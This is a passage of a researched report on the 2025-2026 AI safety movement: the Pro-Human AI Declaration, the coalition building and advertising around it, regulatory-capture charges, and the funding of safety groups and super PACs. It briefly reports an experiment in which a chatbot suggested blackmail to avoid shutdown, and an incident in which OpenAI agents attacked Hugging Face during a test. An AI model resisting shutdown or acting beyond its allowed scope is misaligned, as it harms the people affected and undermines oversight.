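More than 700 people signed the open letter before its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most-cited AI scientists, as well as Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry and two evangelical leaders. The press release named no head of an AI laboratory. The Center for AI Safety, which reported over 50,000 signatures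 in its newsletter soon afterwards, described the signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

Signers gave very different accounts of what they had signed. Tegmark said that experts wanted to "ban" superintelligence, while Stuart Russell said that the statement proposed only to require adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt said that what companies meant by superintelligence was AI that would "groom our kids" and turn people into "slop junkies". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines immoral, unnecessary and dangerous.

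A short demand makes this possible because each signer can supply their own reason for it. It also postpones a disagreement, since a reliable way to control superintelligence would remove Russell's stated objection but probably not Moore's.

### The meeting in New Orleans

The institute then tried to write something longer with people from outside AI. After it tried out the idea at a meeting in Manhattan, about 90 of them met in a New Orleans hotel from 26 to 28 January 2026. Nguyen (2026) reported in The Verge article *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that Tegmark had sent the invitations and that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked in.

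A web page for the meeting, which carries a draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, lists people from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and PauseAI's American branch, along with mothers who had lost children. About a dozen of the hundred or so names belong to the institute's staff, including people it had openly hired to make such connections. One, a moral theologian, was its "U.S. Faith Liaison", and another was its "Labor Outreach and Coalition Builder". A third, who led its religious engagement, described faith communities in his biography as "influential avenues for change" for building bipartisan momentum.

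It invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen companies come to dominate other meetings through their size and money. In 2017, by contrast, the institute produced 23 principles for AI at a conference in Asilomar, California, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk endorsed them. Aguirre said that former colleagues like these now ran corporations that were racing one another.

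The exclusion applied to drafting the declaration but not to signing it. One of the four signers named on the front page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is Mustafa Suleyman, whom *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI* (Shehadi, 2025) identified as chief executive of Microsoft AI. His name may reassure people who think the declaration is hostile to technology, but it is awkward for a document whose preamble accuses companies of racing to replace people.

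The declaration's central phrase, "race to replace", came from the institute. Marianna Richardson, who wrote about the meeting for the G20 Interfaith Forum in *Keep the Future Human*, recalled that Aguirre opened with the phrase and asked for a declaration by the end. The PDF of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* credits the preamble to the institute alone. Other people had more influence on the principles. Participants discussed wealth and power, dignity, freedom and privacy, which correspond closely to three of the five final themes. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union couldn't attend but helped with the drafting. She told Nguyen that her union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

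Participants agreed quickly, and 94% of them approved even the least popular position. Their agreement is less impressive because the institute chose the participants, though it chose people who disagree about most other things.

### What the declaration asks for

The institute released the declaration on 4 March 2026. Its 33 principles fall under five themes.

| Theme | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
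| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | An off-switch for powerful systems; no systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no government bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Tests of chatbots before release, as for drugs; labels on realistic AI-generated content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; a right to delete personal data from training sets |
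| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Liability for defective systems; the usual professional duties for AI that gives medical or legal advice |

AFP counted 34 principles in a report that Dawn carried. The count probably differs because the draft on the meeting's web page lists one principle, "Capability Honesty", under two themes.

About six of the principles, all in the first theme, deal mainly with losing control of advanced AI. Most of the others concern chatbots, jobs, privacy, money or the law, and would make sense to someone who has never heard of superintelligence. The preamble describes the victims by their ordinary roles, as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", and warns of damage to childhood, family, faith and community.

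The principles also vary in how much they commit anyone to. A legislator could fairly easily draft a bill on labelling AI-generated content, but the signers would argue about what liberty means in the principle that AI "must not curtail individual liberty." Judged against the homeless campaigns that Cress and Snow studied, parts of the declaration are clear enough for a campaign to win, and other parts are too general to test.

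The supporters Hardin quoted in the launch release blamed slightly different people. Aguirre spoke of power concentrated in "a handful of billionaires and their machines". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person". Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America told Nguyen about the unfair distribution of wealth and technology leaders' contempt for the average person. Peace groups in the 1980s quarrelled over differences like these, but the declaration's supporters had not yet needed to, because they could endorse a statement of principles without choosing a remedy.

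Endorsing a declaration also does not bind an organization to every provision. According to the PDF of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. In an attached statement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute supported that spirit, added demands for collective bargaining and a say for workers in AI research, and rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. The Future of Life Institute had first told reporters that the AFL-CIO itself had signed, and The Verge had to correct its story. Project Liberty Institute, which works on giving people control of their data, signed with a note that the provisions on liability needed more work.

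### How broad is the coalition?

The preamble uses the phrase "a remarkably broad coalition", which was already in the draft on the meeting's web page. More than 40 organisations backed the declaration at its launch, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, an NBC News report. The count on the declaration's website has since reached 313 organisations and 908 individuals. Anyone who runs an organisation can endorse the declaration by filling in a form, using an institutional email address "if possible".

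The institute published the endorsers' names alongside the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a survey that found large majorities in favour of the principles. One copy of that list has about 310 entries, including 14 repeats. The table below gives approximate totals by type for the remaining 295 or so organisations, some of which could go in more than one row.

| Type of organisation | Approximate number | Examples |
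|---|---|---|
| Labour | 4 | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA |
| Faith | 10 | Congress of Christian Leaders, Buddhism & AI Initiative |
| Parents, children and families | 10 | Parents RISE!, Institute for Family Studies |
| AI safety | 30 | ControlAI, PauseAI, Encode |
| Civic, consumer, political and technology policy | 30 | Public Citizen, Common Cause, Arizona Green Party |
| Small firms, artists, schools and others | 210 | Travel Lemming, Shane Watson Music, an entry that reads "Self" |

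About seven in ten of the endorsers are small businesses, individuals or groups with no obvious constituency. AI safety groups slightly outnumber the labour, faith and family groups combined.

Excluding the last row and every AI safety group leaves about 55 organisations, including evangelicals, trade unionists, bereaved parents, consumer advocates and both left-wing and conservative activists. Nearly all of the best-known ones were there at the launch, so the list then grew about sevenfold without becoming much more varied. It is accurate to call the coalition broad if that means the range of groups involved, but misleading if it means the number.

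The sorting can't show how much the endorsers care, or whether they would have acted without the institute. An AI safety organisation chose the guests, wrote the preamble, commissioned the poll and paid for the advertising that followed. Conveners often do this, and it doesn't make the endorsers' agreement insincere. Weingarten had her own reason for joining. Her union could put only limited pressure on lawmakers by itself, and would worry them more alongside churches and conservatives.

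Some of the organisations that sent people to New Orleans did not endorse the resulting text of 33 principles. The Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union are missing from the list of about 310 endorsements. They may have disagreed with the text, or large organisations may simply be slow to approve so many principles.

Keeping left and right together has proved harder within one organisation than on one list. Humans First, an endorser, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), it held a cross-party meeting in a New York church hall in March and became a group for "grassroots conservatives" a month later. Its new leader, the Trump ally Amy Kremer, said the cross-party plan was "a great idea" in theory, but that left and right used different language and worked differently. In May more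 than 60 supporters of Donald Trump signed the group's letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. Kremer's explanation suggests that a broad coalition may work better as several narrow groups making the same demand.

On 15 September 2026 the institute brought many of the declaration's supporters to Washington for what it called the Pro-Human Assembly. More than 650 people came, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Communications*. The National's *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington* (2026) listed the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, and the Archbishop of San Francisco among the speakers on the programme. NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026) also listed parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just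 resigned from Anthropic, joined them, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Attending in person takes more effort than filling in an online form, so the assembly was better evidence of commitment than the declaration's list of supporters.

Two neighbouring members of Congress from Texas used the common vocabulary for different concerns. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a progressive Democrat, wanted to ban systems "too powerful for humans to control". Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, talked about the dignity of work and God's gift of dominion over the planet. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* reported that Roy had also heard from constituents about data centres' water use and noise. Lori Trahan, the Democrat whom a safety group had attacked in advertisements that year, also spoke.

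Aguirre has since gone further in claiming to represent the public. With Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty, and others, he started the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body of more than 50 organisations. Its slogan is "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." The coalition has not consulted most of the people it claims to represent, and it plans to coordinate policy in state capitals and Washington, which its opponents could reasonably call lobbying.

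### Buying an audience

The institute launched its Protect What's Human advertising campaign a month before the declaration. It could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertisements.

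One advertisement praises the hands that "carve, shape, teach and care" and says that a machine "can't take pride in a hard day's work". The campaign presents workers and children as the people at risk, blames Silicon Valley corporations, and calls for "common-sense safety standards". The launch release does not mention extinction. Aguirre described the campaign as "pro-human" and denied that it was "anti-tech", anticipating the complaint that safety groups oppose progress.

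The release's other spokesperson was Megan Garcia, who brought the first American lawsuit against a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The institute chose the setting in which she spoke, but she had sued long before this campaign and has her own foundation.

The institute is a 501(c)(3), a charity under American tax law, so it could use the advertisements to make people in five states more worried about AI, but not to support candidates.

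The Center for AI Safety also sought a popular audience, two years after leading with scientists. In *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, it announced plans to reach "everyday people" through emotional video advertisements and collaborations with influencers. Sherman called extinction from AI a "brutal truth". The two organisations wanted similar audiences but disagreed, at least in these documents, about how prominently to discuss the worst outcome.

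Because advertisements are expensive and can be skipped, several groups have paid creators who already have followers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through a programme for digital creators and planned to spend $100,000 a month. HitRecord, Gordon-Levitt's media company, has an AI safety fund that works with social media stars to produce "native content", meaning posts that resemble the creator's usual ones. Gordon-Levitt has also been a signer and speaker himself.

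ControlAI's figures show why groups do this. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. One of its sponsored videos promised a "17-Second Trick" that could stop AI from killing the viewer. A view count is evidence only of reach. Some viewers leave before a sponsor's message begins, and others watch all of it and remain unconvinced. Hank Green, who presented the SciShow episode, was apparently unconvinced himself.

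Funders can also train messengers. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, took about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, including former climate activists and someone who had recently switched from making videos about romance novels. During the fellowship, 60% of their content had to concern AI's effects on society. The quota didn't prescribe an opinion, since a video about automation at work counted as well as one about catastrophe.

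Janet Oganah, a fellow who was born in Kenya and has lived mostly in London, posts mainly about AI and jobs. Women make up about 70% of her audience, which includes many people of African descent. "Being in San Francisco makes you realize who is not in the room", she told The Philadelphia Inquirer. She can reach people the movement's older spokespeople would not, but perhaps only if she keeps talking about jobs.

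Creators also depend on clicks. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper. The video then passed 10 million views. One video can't prove that the new title caused the increase, but a result like that gives creators a reason to look for the most frightening detail next time.

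### PauseAI's advice to its speakers

PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* sets rules for how its members should talk about AI. Members should defer to experts, because people's first reaction to a scenario as extreme as an AI disaster is to dismiss it as crazy. They should use simple language and show that they are worried or angry. They should also stress uncertainty, and never say that AI will take over or that it will reach human level by a certain year. PauseAI argues that a significant chance of disaster is enough to justify acting.

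Some of this advice is hard to follow all at once. A frightened speaker who keeps mentioning uncertainty may sound less sure of the danger than she looks, and one who keeps citing professors may not sound like a member of the public. But following all of it would protect PauseAI from the common criticism that doomsday campaigns predict too confidently. PauseAI also forbids rumours, and it forbids AI-generated posts because opponents could call the group hypocritical.

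PauseAI's guidance addresses the despair that Benford found among nuclear disarmament activists. PauseAI tells its members to make listeners feel personally responsible, since "there are no adults in the room", and then to give them hope, on the grounds that governments have already agreed to ban blinding laser weapons and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

PauseAI's rules bar it from taking a position on political parties or on anything besides AI, which should make it easier to work with both Sanders and Bannon. They also forbid "tactical self-censorship". PauseAI complains that some AI governance organisations hide how worried they are, or hold back policies they think necessary, for fear of losing credibility. It argues that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to tell the truth. PauseAI does want members to talk about deepfakes and lost jobs, but as harms that more powerful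 AI will make worse.

By that standard, the Protect What's Human advertisements leave out a great deal. The Future of Life Institute could reply that it has published its views on superintelligence for years and that a one-minute advertisement can't contain everything. The groups also disagree about what AI is. PauseAI instructs its speakers to say that AI "is not just a tool", yet it endorsed the declaration, which presents "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" as the better path.

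## The charge that AI safety serves a narrow interest

Campaigners who claim to speak for humanity face three accusations about whose interests they serve. Critics say that safety rules would entrench the companies that ask for them, that a small network of donors and believers backs groups that look independent, and that talk of extinction is marketing or a distraction. Critics often make these accusations together, but each needs different evidence. Whether a rule would entrench anyone depends on what it requires and whom it covers. Grant records and campaign filings can show who paid whom. The marketing charge is the hardest to check because it is about motives, though a warning that costs a company money is some evidence of its motives.

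The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made two of these accusations in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay he published in June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. He borrowed Yandle's terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers", and used "bootleggers" for the heads of AI companies, who would make more money if the government kept out start-ups and openly published models. The Baptists believed in the danger, but he suspected many of them too, because universities, think tanks and activist groups were paying them to attack AI. Andreessen wanted large companies to build AI as fast as they could, with no protection from competitors. This position is consistent, and it also suits an investor in start-ups. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, later became the main funder of Leading the Future.

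### Would the rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Accusations of it became much louder in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He also cited an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, while taking a test, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

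Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking American competition law. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let them discuss joint limits. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Altman added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law.

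The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected the reactions. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". He said they could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they feared it, and that demanding their preferred rules first would look like blackmail. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the safety movement, accused the leading companies of wanting to "pull the ladder up behind them". It also reported that Vice President JD Vance had compared the campaign to a possible "Trojan horse" for established firms.

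Some critics on the left agreed. The writer Cory Doctorow argued that the American companies would love to stop fighting one another and to be protected from China, and had found a story that might achieve both. His *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026) says they fear their competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they also proposed a way to structure safety talks between the companies.

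President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answered with the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and benefits from it.

Amodei's plan could help the leading developers keep their lead and spend less on defending it. Suppose the leading company is a year ahead of its nearest rival. If a limit slows both companies to the same rate, the leader stays a year ahead for as long as the limit lasts. But a limit that slows only the most capable models would let the rival catch up. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was explaining why companies might accept a slowdown, but the members of a cartel would also want to slow down without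 losing their advantage.

The other way is through the cost of compliance. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford heavy regulation, and reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Few start-ups could pay $200 million a year. If a law required similar evaluations only from the few companies at the frontier, most start-ups would never have to pay for them, but an ambitious one would have to start paying just as it began to compete with those companies.

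On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the executives' public statements and contains no internal documents. The complaint uses Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. It doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves, so sincere concern about AI might not make an agreement legal.

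A cartel like OPEC, the oil exporters' group, also works only if its members cooperate. *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) argues that technology executives are too competitive to form one and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join. This is a good objection to a voluntary pact but a weaker one to a law. Amodei prefers regulation of all American frontier companies partly because it would bind those that refuse to cooperate.

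Earlier lobbying fits the theory of capture badly. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* points out that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have put binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. If they had expected the bill to protect them from small rivals, they would probably have supported it. A company can oppose one safety law and try to shape the next, so this record doesn't clear the 2026 plan of the charge, but it makes it hard to describe safety regulation in general as the industry's idea.

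Anthropic is the exception among the large developers. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic (2026) asked for compulsory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block dangerous models, all of which would restrict Anthropic itself. In the same statement, it asked for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and for action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its model on a better model's answers. Anthropic gave national security as the reason, and it may be right, but these measures would also hold back its competitors.

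Many advocates want rules that would do Anthropic far more damage. A pause would stop it from selling the more capable models its investors are paying for, and the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute seeks would end its most ambitious work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wanted a law limiting how fast AI can improve itself. The entrenchment charge is therefore plausible for parts of his plan, especially joint limits under a waiver, but it describes the movement poorly, since PauseAI, for example, wants to stop Anthropic.

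Even someone who trusts Amodei may not want him to set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but objected to letting the industry police itself, particularly when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection to self-regulation is also an argument for giving the power to a public body, which most safety campaigners want.

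### The donors behind the safety groups

Sacks calls the supposed network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and blames it for the public's negative feelings about AI. Dossier accuses the movement of presenting its members as "mere neutral experts" while pursuing a political project. The charge includes two separate claims, that the groups share donors and that the donors secretly direct them.

The evidence for shared donors is strong. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, listed more than $9 million in general support grants to the Center for AI Safety for 2022 and 2023. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many smaller safety groups. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the cause over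 the past decade. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, were also early investors in Anthropic.

These investments are a real conflict of interest. A donor who owns part of a safety-minded laboratory may gain if the public decides that other laboratories are dangerous. But the money could also lead advocates to propose too little, which is what Daniel Kokotajlo fears from those who are too close to the companies. Sacks worries that such advocates demand too much, and the grant records are compatible with both concerns.

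Open Philanthropy published its grants online, but people who dealt with the recipients often had no reason to check. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A visitor to a senator's office would have taken such a fellow for a member of staff, and might have wanted to know that a foundation with strong views on AI risk was paying the salary.

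The American Conservative makes a similar complaint about METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and investigated the Hugging Face incident. It says Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, and notes that the foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties are worth disclosing but indirect. Anthropic's payments to Accenture are a more ordinary threat to independence, since an evaluator may hesitate to criticise a client.

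Shared funding also hasn't produced a single message. Groups that call for a pause, groups that want safety reports and groups that train congressional staff publicly disagree about tactics, as PauseAI's complaints about its more cautious allies show. The Future of Life Institute has been able to act independently since 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, gave it tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A foundation can still shape a field by deciding which groups survive, without telling them what to say, and grant lists can't measure that influence.

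OpenAI used the courts to look for hidden backers of its critics. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, it sent legal demands to critics including Encode and the Midas Project, two small nonprofits that had campaigned over its conduct. NBC News reported in October that seven groups had received them. The demands covered funding and possible links to Musk, but some covered much more. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered a demand to his home and that it included the group's private communications about SB 53, a California transparency bill that OpenAI had an interest in.

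Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had backed Musk's side in court and that it was reasonable to ask who was paying for this. The question was fair because Musk was a competitor and had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in its early years. But Encode and the Midas Project both said they had no money from him, and the demands for communications about a bill in Sacramento had little to do with whether he funded them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the demands did not look good. OpenAI chose which groups to ask, whereas a disclosure law would have covered every group in the dispute, including those on OpenAI's side.

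### Secret money at Public First Action

The charge of hidden backing is strongest in elections. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, a type of American advocacy organisation that may do some political work without naming its donors. It gives money to super PACs, which must name their donors, but their filings list the source of that money only as "Public First Action", so the public cannot trace it to the original donors.

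Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The company had barred the group from using the first gift to influence elections. Transformer revealed this in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, after asking whether the gift was lawful for a government contractor. News outlets had assumed that the money would pay for election advertisements, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected them. Transformer argued that the mistake had probably helped the group by making it look like a match for Leading the Future.

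Because the restriction kept Anthropic's money from going to the super PACs, their funding must have come from someone else. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* put the amount at $5.5 million or more in spring 2026. Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that, by the beginning of November, federal filings showed transfers from Public First Action of $15.4 million to its Democratic super PAC, $7.9 million to its Republican one and $1 million to a bipartisan one. The group has not named the people or companies that provided this $24.3 million.

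Some donors gave directly to the super PACs and so appear in the filings. They include the Anthropic researchers Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that using a nonprofit to shield other donors "seems pretty standard". *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money in July. Anthropic's employees have also given directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 such donations, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March. OpenAI's employees had given about $300,000, and many of the larger donors among them seemed to work on safety.

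Anthropic's restriction limits election spending less than it appears to. Tax rules usually allow a 501(c)(4) to spend up to about half its money on election work, so a large gift for public education raises the amount the group may spend on elections with other donors' money. Public education can also look a lot like campaigning. One of Public First Action's advertisements told viewers that New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked them to call him in support of AI safeguards.

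Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so by the group's account the other $60 million came from elsewhere. That money could have come from thousands of worried citizens or from a handful of rich ones. The group, which lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue, could settle the question by publishing a list of its donors.

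The table compares its network with Leading the Future's.

| | Public First Action | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Stricter rules for AI developers | Light federal rules |
| Largest known donors | Anthropic, $40 million, not for use in elections | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, about $100 million; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million |
| Donors to its super PACs | Mostly unnamed, through the nonprofit | Named |
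| Linked nonprofit with unnamed donors | Public First Action itself | Build American AI |
| Super PAC for each party | Jobs and Democracy (Democrats), Defending Our Values (Republicans) | Think Big (Democrats), American Mission (Republicans) |
| Spending on the midterms | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |

The spending totals in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* make it difficult to describe Public First Action as much less well funded than the industry's campaign, as its supporters could in the spring. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks had already spent $50.7 million on the primaries.

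Voters would have learned little from the advertisements about either side's donors or aims. Koltai found that Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Republican "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's super PACs also changed their attitude to Trump to suit the audience, and none of these advertisements, from either side, mentioned AI.

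### Is extinction a sales pitch?

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, made the marketing charge days before Amodei's essay. He said that AI companies were stressing security because they planned to sell security products, and asked, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Others suspected that Amodei was advertising Anthropic's coming share sale, reasoning that a product that might end the world would seem powerful and so attract investors. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists this among several readings of the essay but chooses to take Amodei at his word.

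Some of Anthropic's conduct is compatible with Huang's theory. The company said its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and it gave the model to a limited group of cyber defenders so they could fix the flaws first. A careful developer would keep a dangerous model from the public, but doing so also gave Anthropic excellent publicity.

If fear were good for business, though, we would expect executives to express more of it as their businesses grew. Obsolete checked this in late 2024 by collecting statements by the heads of the largest technology companies. Apart from Musk, none of them had explicitly said that AI might cause extinction, and several had dismissed the idea. In 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. By 2023, after ChatGPT had succeeded, he said he didn't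 think we would all go extinct. Amodei was also writing more about AI's benefits.

This argument has weakened since then, because in September 2026 the heads of several leading companies publicly asked for a slower pace, and they also did some things that cost them money. OpenAI had stopped training its most capable model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Two weeks is not long, and the company had just suffered an embarrassing accident, but stopping a training run is expensive if the only aim is publicity. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, though this would be better evidence if the company published the figures.

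People who left these companies have less to gain from the warnings. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, expecting to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares, but he couldn't have known that it would. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026 is less clear-cut, because critics suspected a coordinated campaign. Dossier found it suspicious that Amodei didn't condemn Coxon and then agreed with him. But Amodei had been warning about AI for years, so he would have agreed with Coxon with or without a plan.

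When an employee resigns to speak out, it is hard to explain this as marketing for the company, particularly if the employee wants laws that would hurt it. Former employees can have other motives, such as attention, a book or a job at a nonprofit.

The charge that AI safety distracts from present harms comes mostly from people who want stronger rules on those harms. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money for the opposing AI camps had polarised the field. In her view, this undermined policy just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Officials have limited time, and donors who pay for work on catastrophes could have paid for work on discrimination. Campaign records can't show what those officials and donors would have done otherwise. The 2026 declaration,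 which makes many demands about children, privacy and work, suggests that at least some safety groups no longer treat preventing catastrophes and reducing present harms as competing causes.

People who profit from a warning have a reason to exaggerate it, but the warning may still be true. Their motive matters most when we have only their word for the danger, and much less when we can inspect the evidence. We have more than OpenAI's word for the agents' attack on Hugging Face, since METR investigated it and Hugging Face, as a victim, had no reason to flatter OpenAI. Claims about how fast Anthropic's models are improving themselves depend much more on Anthropic's word. Outside evaluators could reduce this problem if somebody other than the company chose and paid them.

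### The same test for the industry

Those who make this charge have interests too. Nvidia sells chips, and developers would need fewer of them in a slowdown. Cohere competes with the companies that Gomez called a cartel, and Andreessen Horowitz holds a large stake in OpenAI as well as stakes in start-ups. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Sacks backs Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that does not have to name its donors and plans to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda.

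Leading the Future deserves credit for naming its super PAC's donors, which Public First Action mostly doesn't do. But Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for industry-friendly federal rules and doesn't disclose its donors. Brockman gives in a "personal capacity", so OpenAI can say it is staying out of the elections, although its policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). Brockman backed out of giving a second $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

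The industry's super PACs have also been accused of hiding where their money goes. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The complaint concerns whom the super PACs paid, not who funded them.

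The clearest example of a company behind a group with a grassroots-sounding name comes from California. The San Francisco Standard reported in 2026 that OpenAI was funding the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which had asked child-safety organisations for support, and that some of those organisations had not known about the company's role. People who hear from a parents' coalition expect parents to run it, although a careful reader might have guessed OpenAI's involvement because the company had openly backed a ballot measure with almost the same name. The Future of Life Institute set a better standard by putting its own name on the declaration it organised and on the launch of its advertising campaign.

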